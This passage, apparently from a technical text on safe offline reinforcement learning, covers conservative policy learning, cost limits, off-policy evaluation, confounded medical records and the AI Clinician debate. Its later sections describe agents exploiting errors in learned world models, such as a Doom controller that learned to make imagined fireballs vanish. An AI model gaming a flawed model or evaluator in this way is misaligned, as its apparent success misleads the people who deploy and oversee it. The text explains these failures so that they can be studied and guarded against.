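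Researchers at Microsoft tested SPIBB in a grid world with 25 states and four actions. They collected a log and trained a policy on it many times, then averaged performance over the worst 1% of runs. Every algorithm improved on the old policy on average, but ordinary reinforcement learning occasionally produced very bad policies. SPIBB's worst runs were much better than the other algorithms' worst runs. The researchers also proved that SPIBB is reliable for problems with finitely many states and actions, and got good results with a neural network in a larger navigation task.

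This protection is useful for a factory whose present controller works well, but less useful if the controller occasionally takes a harmful action. If the fast descent in the example sometimes crushes a part, 50 records are too few to justify changing its probability, so the basic version leaves it at 5%. Reproducing the old policy also requires knowing its action probabilities or estimating them from the log.

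### Familiar and still dangerous

All these methods measure how much data supports an action, not whether the action is safe. Suppose the old controller swung the arm at full speed past the technician's access hatch millions of times, almost always with nobody there. The log then has so many examples of the swing that a penalty for scarce data won't discourage it. The swing also places many parts per hour, so if the reward counts only parts, the agent will favour it even with perfectly accurate value estimates.

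The trained policy can also still drift into states missing from the log, as Kumar and colleagues note about CQL, and the methods above guarantee nothing about what happens there.

Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes in simulation and compared its worst episode with its average. Policies trained with live trials varied little between episodes, while every offline algorithm they tested, including their own, produced policies that sometimes did far worse than their average. Results also depended on when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to unfamiliar states, and they question whether such methods are ready for safety-critical use. Their evidence comes from a handful of simulated robots, but average benchmark scores hide this sort of failure.

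Staying close to the data can also be unsafe when the world changes. If the factory installs a new gripper with smoother fingers, the log still contains millions of successful grasps with the old one. A pessimistic method trained on that log will still favor the old grip force because it has the most support in the data, although that force may now let parts slip. Ni and colleagues cite several studies in which offline policies became brittle when the dynamics or the task changed after data collection.

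### A final policy or a starting point

Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should often produce a starting point for adaptation, rather than a final policy, when the policy will keep improving through interaction after deployment. Strong conservatism then has a drawback, because later live training will rarely try an action that offline training left with almost no probability, even if that action would have turned out to be good.

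They want the offline stage to preserve memory of recent events, some willingness to try uncertain actions, and the ability to correct a mistake. One Bayesian approach is to keep several models of the world that all fit the log but make different predictions about what it does not contain, and to train a policy to do well across them. For the arm, shiny parts might grip normally in one model and slip in another. A policy trained on both could lift a new part a centimetre, read the arm's fingertip sensors and then choose how fast to swing. It would adapt without any change to the network's weights, because its actions depend on what it has just observed.

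Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may remain necessary, and argue that an adaptive policy can still avoid risk. They acknowledge that relaxing conservatism brings back the overestimation it was meant to prevent, that most benchmarks don't test whether a policy improves after deployment, and that the theory is largely undeveloped. The demonstrations they cite of adaptive policies beating fixed ones come from simple, bandit-like problems.

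Defenders of conservatism can reply that this argument holds only where mistakes do little harm. A robot arm has to try an uncertain action to learn from it, and the first try may cause an accident. If the operator doesn't let the arm adjust its behaviour during operation, the arm can't use what it learns, so trying the action for information adds only risk. Even if the arm adapts with its weights frozen, its behaviour depends on its recent history, so testers have many more situations to check.

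Fine-tuning a policy through live interaction can also make it worse. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline policies can perform arbitrarily badly once deployed and that fine-tuning them may take a lot of interaction. In one simulated swimming task, the same algorithm improved, stalled or got worse depending on the random seed. They propose training several policies and dividing the live trials among those that look most promising, which assumes that some bad episodes on the machine are acceptable.

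The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Ni and colleagues' argument applies only if the policy can keep learning. For the arm, trying a slightly firmer grip on a part carries little risk and is easy to undo, so a policy that can adapt its grip makes sense. Trying a faster swing near a person could injure them, so the same reasoning doesn't justify letting the policy experiment there.

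### Learning under a limit on harm

Offline learning with a safety cost still aims to maximise return while keeping expected cost under a limit, but it has to estimate both return and cost from the log. A common method maximises J_r − w · (J_c − b), where J_r is the policy's expected return, J_c its expected total cost per episode and b the limit. During training, the method raises the weight w when the estimated cost is above the limit, so that safety counts for more, and lowers it when the cost is below.

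Because the limit applies to the average cost per episode, a policy can meet it and still cause rare disasters. A policy meets a limit of 25, for example, if 39 episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 1,000. The limit also ignores severity unless the cost signal includes it. If every contact counts as 1, a light touch on a sleeve counts the same as a broken wrist. A designer can limit the cost of the worst episodes or forbid certain events at every step, but a log with few severe events provides little evidence that a policy would comply.

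The cost estimate has the same gaps as the reward estimate, but for cost, underestimating is the dangerous error. An underestimate lowers the weight w, so safety has almost no effect on training just when the policy is becoming more dangerous. A pessimistic method must therefore raise cost estimates for unfamiliar actions. Applying CQL's correction to cost without reversing its sign would make those actions look safer.

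Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when every action has a fixed outcome, values computed from the log are exact for policies that use only recorded transitions. This holds for any reward function, including a safety penalty. But real accidents depend partly on chance, so a log can miss them. If a swing hits someone once in a million trips, a log of 100,000 trips has about a 90% chance of showing no contact, in which case the computed penalty for the swing will be zero.

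### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, select whole episodes that look safe and train a policy to copy them, instead of estimating the cost of each action. The method is meant for settings where nobody can write a reliable cost function but people can judge which of two short clips looks safer.

A network learns to assign each state a safety value from comparisons of which of two clips is safer. The difference between the clips' total values determines the predicted chance that one is safer than the other. Each episode's score is the average value of its states. A labeller then checks 200 randomly chosen episodes and records only whether each exceeded the cost limit. The procedure starts with the 15% of episodes with the highest scores and tests whether more than 25% of them are over the limit. If the evidence rules that out, it tries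 a larger selection, and it stops at the first one that fails. Behaviour cloning on the last selection that passed produces the policy.

About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will fall in the top 15%. At the study's settings, the selection passes if no more than about four of those 30 went over the limit. If even this first selection fails, the method falls back on a cautious selection and marks it as uncertified.

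Under the guarantee, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the episodes are over the limit. The guarantee doesn't directly cover how the cloned policy will behave, and it doesn't mean that each certificate is 90% likely to be right. For example, on the simulated Ant robot, repeated draws of the 200 labels led to a certificate less than 1% of the time, and all of those certificates were wrong.

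Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for offline learning with safety costs. Five involve simulated robots with a speed limit, and ten involve a simple robot or car that must navigate around hazards. The table gives average return and cost for nine of the tasks. Returns are not comparable across tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | Cloning the whole log: return / cost | Curated log: return / cost |
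|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2,596 / 106 | 2,124 / 3 |
| Hopper | 20 | 993 / 131 | 998 / 3 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 120 / 92 | 116 / 59 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 8.5 / 7.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 17.5 / 36.9 | 7.2 / 8.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 15.0 / 76.6 | 6.2 / 20.8 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 7.5 / 50.9 | −0.1 / 14.3 |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 11.7 / 66.6 | 4.4 / 28.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 42.0 / 158.8 | 35.8 / 87.2 |

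Cloning the whole log exceeded the limit on 13 of the 15 tasks, which shows that a policy can inherit unsafe behaviour by staying close to its data. The curated policies stayed within the limit on 12 tasks, but only four of those 12 policies had a certificate. The other eight came from the cautious fallback. Improving safety sometimes reduced performance sharply. The return fell by more than half on PointGoal1, and the robot achieved practically nothing on PointButton1.

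The failures have different causes. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, no selection from the logs was good enough. Even a policy cloned only from episodes within the limit exceeded it, with average costs of 33 and 44. On Swimmer, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over the limit, well under the 25% target, yet the policy's cost was almost three times the limit. A policy cloned from a larger, uncertified selection had a cost of about 15, which suggests that the smaller selection contained too little data to learn from.

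Methods that optimised return under a cost limit did worse, even though they used a cost for every transition. Three of them met the limit on five, four and two tasks respectively. CDT, which met it on five, predicts actions from a requested return and cost. Requesting lower costs barely helped on the navigation tasks, but when Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on certified selections from four tasks, all 36 runs stayed within the limit.

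They also tried the weighted cloning that IQL uses, with exact safety values in place of learned ones. The resulting policies had costs as high as 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a limit of 20. Avoiding a hazard often takes a sequence of moves, and weighting each move separately can break up the sequence. The results are good evidence for selecting whole episodes, at least on these tasks.

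The comparisons between clips made only a small difference. A classifier trained on just the 200 labels produced policies within the limit on 11 tasks, one fewer than the full method. The labels and comparisons came from the benchmark's own cost function, so the study didn't test the method with human judges, who might miss a hazard or disagree about it.

Even the successful results concern average cost. Haroon and Fleming ran the finished policies and calculated an upper bound on how often an episode goes over its limit. Across all 15 tasks, including the three failures, the bound was 22.4% for the curated policies and 62.7% for policies that cloned the whole log. The improvement is large, but a factory could not accept an arm that might break its contact limit in one trip out of five.

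## Judging a policy from old records before it is used

A developer who trains offline usually has many candidate policies to choose from, because every method has adjustable settings and every training run turns out differently. If live trials are too dangerous for training, they are often too dangerous for comparing the candidates as well. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, call such comparisons on real systems costly and often infeasible. *Off-policy evaluation* instead uses records of what another policy did to estimate how a new policy would perform.

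### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling, which corrects for oversampled accidents in a simulator, can also correct for a change of policy. Each recorded episode gets a weight that is high if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions:

estimated return = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ

wᵢ = the product, over all steps of episode i, of π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

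N is the number of episodes and Rᵢ is the return of episode i. Suppose the factory arm makes one decision per trip. The old controller descended slowly 80% of the time and fast 20% of the time, and the new policy would choose each speed half the time. A slow trip then has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a fast trip has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 95% of slow trips and 85% of fast trips succeeded, the new policy's estimated success rate is 90%, which is correct.

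The method requires the old policy's action probabilities, and it works only if the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take. It does not require a value network.

Long episodes make the estimate unreliable because the ratios multiply. Suppose the new policy always takes one action in each state, and the old policy chose that action half the time at each of 20 steps. Only about one episode in a million (0.5²⁰) matches the new policy at every step, and all the others have a weight of zero. A log of 100,000 episodes has about a 9% chance of containing a match. Without one, the estimated return is 0. If the log contains one match and that episode earned the maximum return of 1, its weight of 1,048,576 makes the estimate about 10.5. The estimate would be correct on average over many such logs, but it is unusable when it comes from only one.

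The arm makes about 60 decisions per trip. If the new policy has a 50% chance of agreeing with the old one at each decision, the two-year log of 10.5 million trips would almost certainly contain no trip where they agree on every decision. At 95% agreement, about 4.6% of trips would match, or nearly half a million. Importance sampling therefore suits small changes to an existing policy.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns but introduces bias. For example, with a single matching episode, the estimate equals that episode's return.

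The *effective sample size* gives a rough idea of how many records the estimate really rests on:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If one record in 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the rest have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 4.

### Fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimates

*Fitted Q evaluation* trains a value network for one fixed policy. It works like Q-learning, except that the target uses the action the policy would take next instead of the highest-rated action:

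target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Because the method does not take a maximum over actions, it does not systematically favor those with overestimated values. It can also learn from every transition in the log, including those from episodes that don't match the new policy, so its estimates vary much less than importance sampling's. But if π(s′) is an action that isn't in the log, the network still has to extrapolate its value, and the final estimate doesn't show how much it depends on extrapolation.

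A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the value network and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, it is

estimated return = (1/N) · Σ [ V(sᵢ) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

where V(s) is the network's prediction for the new policy's own choice. Suppose the new policy always descends fast and the network predicts that this succeeds 95% of the time. The log has 1,000 trips, of which 200 were fast, so each of these has a weight of 5. Only 170 of them succeeded, where the network predicted 190. The correction is 5 × (170 − 190)/1,000 = −0.10, which brings the estimate down to the true 85%.

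The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the network or the action probabilities are right. For long episodes, the method applies the correction at every step, and the weights still multiply. If no records match the new policy, the estimate is just the network's uncorrected guess.

### How well the estimates rank policies

To choose among candidate policies, an evaluation method only needs to rank them correctly. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) tested this on simulated control tasks. They ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to find its true return, then compared the true ranking with the estimated one using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

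The rank correlation was 0.69 on the first group of tasks and 0.25 on the second. If the returns and estimates are roughly normally distributed, these correlations correspond to ordering about 75% and 58% of pairs of policies correctly, compared with 50% by chance. In the first group, the data came from agents that were still learning, so it covered many situations, and the candidate policies came from offline training on the same data. In the second group, the data came from sources such as human operators, random exploration and trained policies that explored little, and the candidates came from separate live training. The factory arm falls somewhere between the two groups, because its candidates come from its own log, but that log records a careful controller that did much the same thing on every trip.

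No method was best everywhere. Fitted Q evaluation and simulation in a learned model clearly beat importance sampling on the first group. On the second group, fitted Q evaluation had the smallest errors, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked the policies better. When fitted Q evaluation failed, it badly overestimated the value of poor policies, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake when choosing a policy to run on a machine.

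### Choosing settings without live tests

Published results for offline methods often depend on live tests, despite the name. Researchers train with many settings, run every resulting policy in the simulator and report the best. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov showing that each algorithm's performance changes with the number of live evaluations allowed.

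In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets to measure how much the settings matter, and ran each policy for 100 episodes. For 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, performance varied more between settings than between random seeds. On tasks with continuous commands, most of the improvement came from the first 25 to 50 settings they tried. Testing 25 to 50 policies on the factory arm, for 100 trips each, would take four to eight hours, and most of the policies controlling the real machine in that time would be bad.

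The algorithm that wins a published comparison may not be the best one for a new task. Omi and colleagues drew random benchmarks of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets from their collection, and the overall winner failed to come first in 20–25% of these benchmarks. Rankings also carried over poorly between data recorded from people, scripted controllers and trained agents.

Off-policy evaluation could replace the live tests, but most evaluation methods also have settings to choose. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, develop ways to choose between evaluators from data alone and test them in one simulated environment. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have usually tuned fitted Q evaluation with live data. Their approach trains several models of the environment on the log, runs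 each candidate policy in them and selects the settings with the highest median return.

The predictions of Fellows and colleagues had a strong and statistically significant correlation with true returns on six of ten tuning tasks. Fitted Q evaluation achieved this on four, and importance sampling and doubly robust estimates on one each. Over a wider set of 28 tasks, the new method achieved it on 18. This is progress, and the settings selected with the new method did as well as or better than those selected with the older evaluators. But on the other ten of the 28 tasks, a developer would have had a weak signal or none, even in simulations far simpler than a factory. The approach also relies on learned models, whose errors a policy can exploit.

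### Releasing a policy only if a lower bound beats the old one

Picking the candidate with the highest estimate tends to select a policy whose value has been overestimated, just as Q-learning's maximum favours overestimated actions. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement to guard against this. The procedure divides the log in two and uses the first part to find a promising policy. It then uses the second part to compute a lower bound on that policy's average return, usually with importance sampling and at 95% confidence. The developer replaces the old policy only if this bound is above the old policy's performance.

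A candidate that is worse than the old policy has at most a 5% chance of passing any single test. But a developer who tries 20 worse candidates has up to a 64% chance that at least one passes, if the results are independent. Reusing the held-out records to improve a failed candidate also weakens the 5% guarantee.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on how much the new policy differs from the old one. Suppose the old policy succeeds 85% of the time and the new one 90%. If the new policy changes a single decision, where the old one chose between two options with equal probability, about 1,100 held-out episodes are enough to bring the bound within five percentage points of the estimate. If it changes 20 such decisions, about a billion episodes are needed. Even with enough episodes, the new policy passes only about half the time, because the estimate can fall above or below the true value.

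These figures use the normal distribution, so the 95% is approximate. A strict guarantee requires an inequality that holds for any distribution. The simplest one, Hoeffding's, requires about 2,400 episodes in the first case and 660 trillion in the second. Thomas and colleagues devised a tighter inequality for the rare, enormous weights that importance sampling produces. They also offer approximate versions that need less data to pass a good policy.

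Because the bound concerns average return, a policy that places 5% more parts but injures someone once in 10,000 trips could still pass.

### When the log leaves out why someone acted

All these estimates assume that the log records everything that influenced both the action and its outcome. A *hidden confounder* is such an influence that is missing from the log. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. If the sales data don't include the season, an agent that learns from them may conclude that higher prices increase sales.

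In medicine, the confounder is often how sick the patient is. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in very sick patients and from 10% to 5% in the others, and doctors give it mostly to the very sick:

| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 very sick | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| 500 less sick | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
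| All 1,000 | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, but if the records omit severity, the death rate is 33% with the drug and 18% without it. A policy learned from these records would withhold the drug. Importance sampling would not correct the error. Half of all patients went without the drug, so every untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated death rate for never treating anyone is still 18%. The true rate would be 30%, compared with 22.5% if everyone got the drug.

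If the records include severity, the same formula gives the right answer. Only 20% of the very sick patients went untreated, so each of those 100 patients gets a weight of 5. The 400 less sick patients who went untreated each get a weight of 1.25. The estimate is then (5 × 50 + 1.25 × 40)/1,000, or 30%.

More records do not help if they still omit severity. With a million patients, the estimate would still be 18%, but its confidence interval would be much narrower, so a high-confidence test would pass the harmful policy almost every time.

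*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag produced this failure in a sepsis simulator. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes from the learner. Weighted importance sampling and a learned model both overestimated how well the resulting policy would perform, and it did poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

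Factory logs can have the same gap. If operators slow the arm whenever they hear a bearing grinding, and the log doesn't record sound, slow movements will coincide with dropped parts. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for a hidden confounder by using a variable that affects the outcome only through the action. Shao's example is the price of fuel, which changes what airlines charge but not how many people want to fly. These methods need strong assumptions, and statistics alone cannot confirm that a log includes every confounder.

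### The AI Clinician

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is the best-known test of these methods on real records. Doctors use intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but disagree about the best balance between the two. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, published by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues in 2018, presented a policy for choosing the doses.

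Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of admissions in Boston. The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). They optimised its policy for survival to 90 days, with returns from −100 to +100.

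The researchers claimed that the estimated value of the AI Clinician's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors' choices, and that in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doses doctors gave happened to match the AI Clinician's. Including this second group, the study covered about 100,000 patients, according to Wighton's announcement for Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

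*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how fragile both kinds of evidence can be. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote it. The team used records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database. They trained a similar policy, which chose among 25 dose combinations, on four-fifths of the patients and tried to evaluate it on the other 3,855.

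On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks against 13 for the whole group. A short stay involves fewer treatment decisions, so the doctors' choices are more likely to match the policy's throughout. Even a policy that always chose doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

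Plain importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A weighted version gave plausible values, but it ranked a policy of never treating anyone highest, because the patients who received neither treatment were already less sick. The learned policy scored better than the doctors' under a doubly robust estimate, but this advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling. A model built from the data gave the learned policy an even higher value of about 70, although saving every patient would be worth only about 50 if their stays were of average length.

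The comparison of matching doses was no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the doses patients received and the doses their policy recommended, and found that mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. Plots for random doses and for no treatment showed a similar pattern, and for vasopressors the three plots were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so a large gap mostly meant that a patient had received a high dose, and doctors give high doses to the sickest patients.

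The learned policies were also unstable. The team grouped patients into 100 states with a standard clustering algorithm, and repeating the procedure from different random starting points changed the recommended treatment about three-quarters of the time.

These results show that a harmful policy could have produced much the same evidence as the AI Clinician did, particularly the pattern in matching doses. They come from a different policy, so they don't show that the AI Clinician's advice is bad. Gottesman and colleagues still consider the records valuable, but because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried", they recommend looking for small improvements on what doctors already do.

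Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician directly in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They complained that complex methods and very large datasets had let many researchers respond to rising medical costs and public demands for accountability with relatively little oversight. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied with more details of their analysis in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They maintained that the system shows how reinforcement learning can produce useful recommendations, and said that their framework differed from previous work and had to bridge two very different research communities. Such a dispute can expose mistakes in how old records are analysed, but researchers need to study patients whose doctors follow the advice to establish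 whether it saves lives.

Later work has not closed this gap. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described evaluation as a severe challenge and proposed another off-policy method. The study of prescription decisions used 24 patient scenarios to examine how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect what doctors prescribe, but did not measure benefit to patients. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither treatment about 25% of the time, and every learned policy did so less often. Such systematic differences reduce the number of records that match a learned policy.

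Wanjari's 2026 policy illustrates the current state of evaluation. In the last steps of a hospital stay, it agreed with doctors 86% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary IQL, and its own value network's estimated values were slightly higher for its choices than for theirs. Agreement with doctors is reassuring, but it can't show that the policy is better than they are. The value network's estimates can't show this either, because they themselves need checking.

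### Rejecting a policy and certifying one

It is easier to show from old records that a policy is bad than that it is safe. Suppose the arm's log includes 400 trips in which the old controller behaved just as a new policy would, and the arm dropped the part on 40 of them. The new policy's true drop rate is then probably between 7% and 13%, so a factory that can tolerate only 1% should reject the policy without running it. This assumes that the 400 trips were not unusually difficult.

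Suppose that none of the 400 trips involved contact with a person. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the contact rate is about 0.75%, so at 600 trips an hour there could still be four or five contacts an hour. To support a limit of one contact in 10,000 trips, the log would need about 30,000 matching trips without a contact, with people near the arm as often as they will be under the new policy. Even if none of the 25 matching patients in the sepsis study had suffered a serious side effect, their records could only have ruled out a rate above about 11%.

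## How an agent exploits the errors of a learned world model

A log often contains too few trips that match a new policy to show whether the policy is safe. A learned world model can generate as many trips as the developer wants, and simulated collisions hurt nobody. But the model is also trained on limited data, and an optimiser searching the model for high predicted reward tends to find behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

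### Training a world model and putting it to use

Many newer world models output probabilities for several possible next states instead of a single prediction, for instance a 90% chance that the part stays in the gripper and a 10% chance that it slips. Training raises the *likelihood*, the probability the model gave to what happened next. Models also differ in what they predict. Some predict compressed camera images, while others generate the next image in full. A few, such as the game-playing program MuZero, predict only what planning requires, mainly rewards and values.

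*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a finished model: planning, training on imagined rollouts, and testing, in which a policy acts inside the model and the developer counts how often it succeeds. In planning, a wrong prediction can cause a wrong movement at once, though the next camera image gives the planner a chance to correct it. A policy trained on imagined rollouts may no longer need the model, but it keeps any habits that the model's errors rewarded.

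### How small errors grow

Each prediction in an imagined rollout starts from the previous one and so inherits its errors, as *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) sets out. Suppose each step adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e · (Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a rounded version of this formula. If e is a tenth of a millimetre, the arm's predicted position could be wrong by the following amounts:

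| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 mm | 1 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 20 | 0.9 mm | 2 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 60 | 1 mm | 6 mm | 30 cm |

L is below 1 where small differences shrink, as when a funnel guides a part into place, and above 1 where they grow, as when a part teeters on the rim of its slot.

The formula assumes that e stays the same, but it often rises during a rollout. A model trained only on real states as inputs has not been trained on the slightly wrong states it produces itself. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) adds that a planner free to choose any commands often pushes the model into states that were rare or absent in training, where its errors are large. A planner that gets a new camera image every tenth of a second can discard the accumulated error each time, but a policy trained on imagined 60-step trips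 doesn't get that correction. This is one reason many methods keep imagined rollouts short.

### Why a longer search can find a worse plan

A search over many plans tends to pick those whose scores the model overestimates, just as the maximum in Q-learning favours overrated actions. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 motions, of which 20 would put the part in its slot. The model correctly predicts success for those 20 and wrongly predicts it for 50 others. Its predictions are correct for 99.5% of the motions, yet 50 of the 70 that look successful will fail. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues more generally that optimisation concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data, so a low predicted error is not enough evidence that a plan will work.

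Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by running a planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search. They used world models released by other researchers and a common planner called the cross-entropy method. In each round, it samples 300 command sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results and samples the next 300 to resemble them. In a task called Wall, where an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the results the model predicted for the chosen plan kept improving.

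After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the Wall problems that some earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so a longer search doesn't always do much harm.

Predicted cost, the quantity the planner minimises, was almost no help in telling failed plans from successful ones. Keeping every command within the range seen in training reduced the Wall figure from 52% to 37%. The same limit made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, because the model also mispredicted unusual sequences of ordinary commands. On Wall, the researchers traced the bad plans to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. Planning with a model fine-tuned on corrected labels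 succeeded 82% of the time.

More aggressive optimisation doesn't always exploit a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return each planner predicted with the return it received in a simulated navigation task. All the planners overestimated their return by similar amounts, about 2.1 when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.5 when planning 30 steps ahead. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. Much of the shared overestimation probably came from the value estimates, which the researchers deliberately trained to favour the better outcomes in the data.

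### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers then learned to play entirely inside this model.

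In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the prediction network's internal state, which gave it more ways to steer the predictions.

The model predicted a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly it picked among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at several temperatures and tested each in the real game:

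| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

With the model's randomness set to 0.10, its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent survived almost the full minute in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, and at 1.15 the model was harder than the real game. At 1.30 it was so hard that the agent learned less.

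Choosing the controller that scored highest in the model would have selected the one that scored lowest in the actual environment. Across the five temperatures, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.7.

### Why better predictions need not give better control

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that training a world model to predict more accurately may not improve control, because training rewards accuracy on average, while control depends on accuracy in particular situations.

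Suppose the factory arm makes a trip with 57 steps of free motion and three steps in which its fingers touch the part. Model A is off by 0.1 mm in free motion and by 5 mm during contact. Model B is off by 1.5 mm in free motion and by 0.5 mm during contact. Model A has the lower average squared error (1.3 mm² against 2.2 mm²), but Model B is much more useful for planning a grasp.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. They compared the likelihood each model assigned to data with the reward a planner earned using that model. The planner tended to earn more reward with models that assigned a higher likelihood to expert data. This relationship disappeared when they measured likelihood on data from the whole range of possible states.

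They then altered one of the cart models to lower the planner's reward without lowering the likelihood. They changed only the network's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Models aren't normally trained to lower the reward, but the experiment shows that a model with a good prediction score can still make the planner perform badly.

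Giving more weight to transitions near a good trajectory helped when data were scarce, but this requires knowing such a trajectory in advance, and a model trained too narrowly made the planner less robust to small deviations. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), describes the weak link between model accuracy and good actions as a recurring finding and reviews several families of remedies.

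### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can be wrong without being exploitable. It defines exploitation by how two models rank policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π in the real environment and J′(π) for its expected return in the world model. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

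J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

For example, a slow grasp might be worth 0.90 and a fast one 0.70, while the model predicts 0.90 for the slow grasp and 0.95 for the fast one. Optimising inside the model would then replace the better policy with the worse one. By this definition, a model that overrates every policy by the same amount isn't exploitable, because the ranking stays the same. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) instead describes exploitation as a predicted return that exceeds the real one. A factory has to consider both ranking errors and overestimates, because a model that ranks every policy correctly can still make the best one look safe enough when it isn't.

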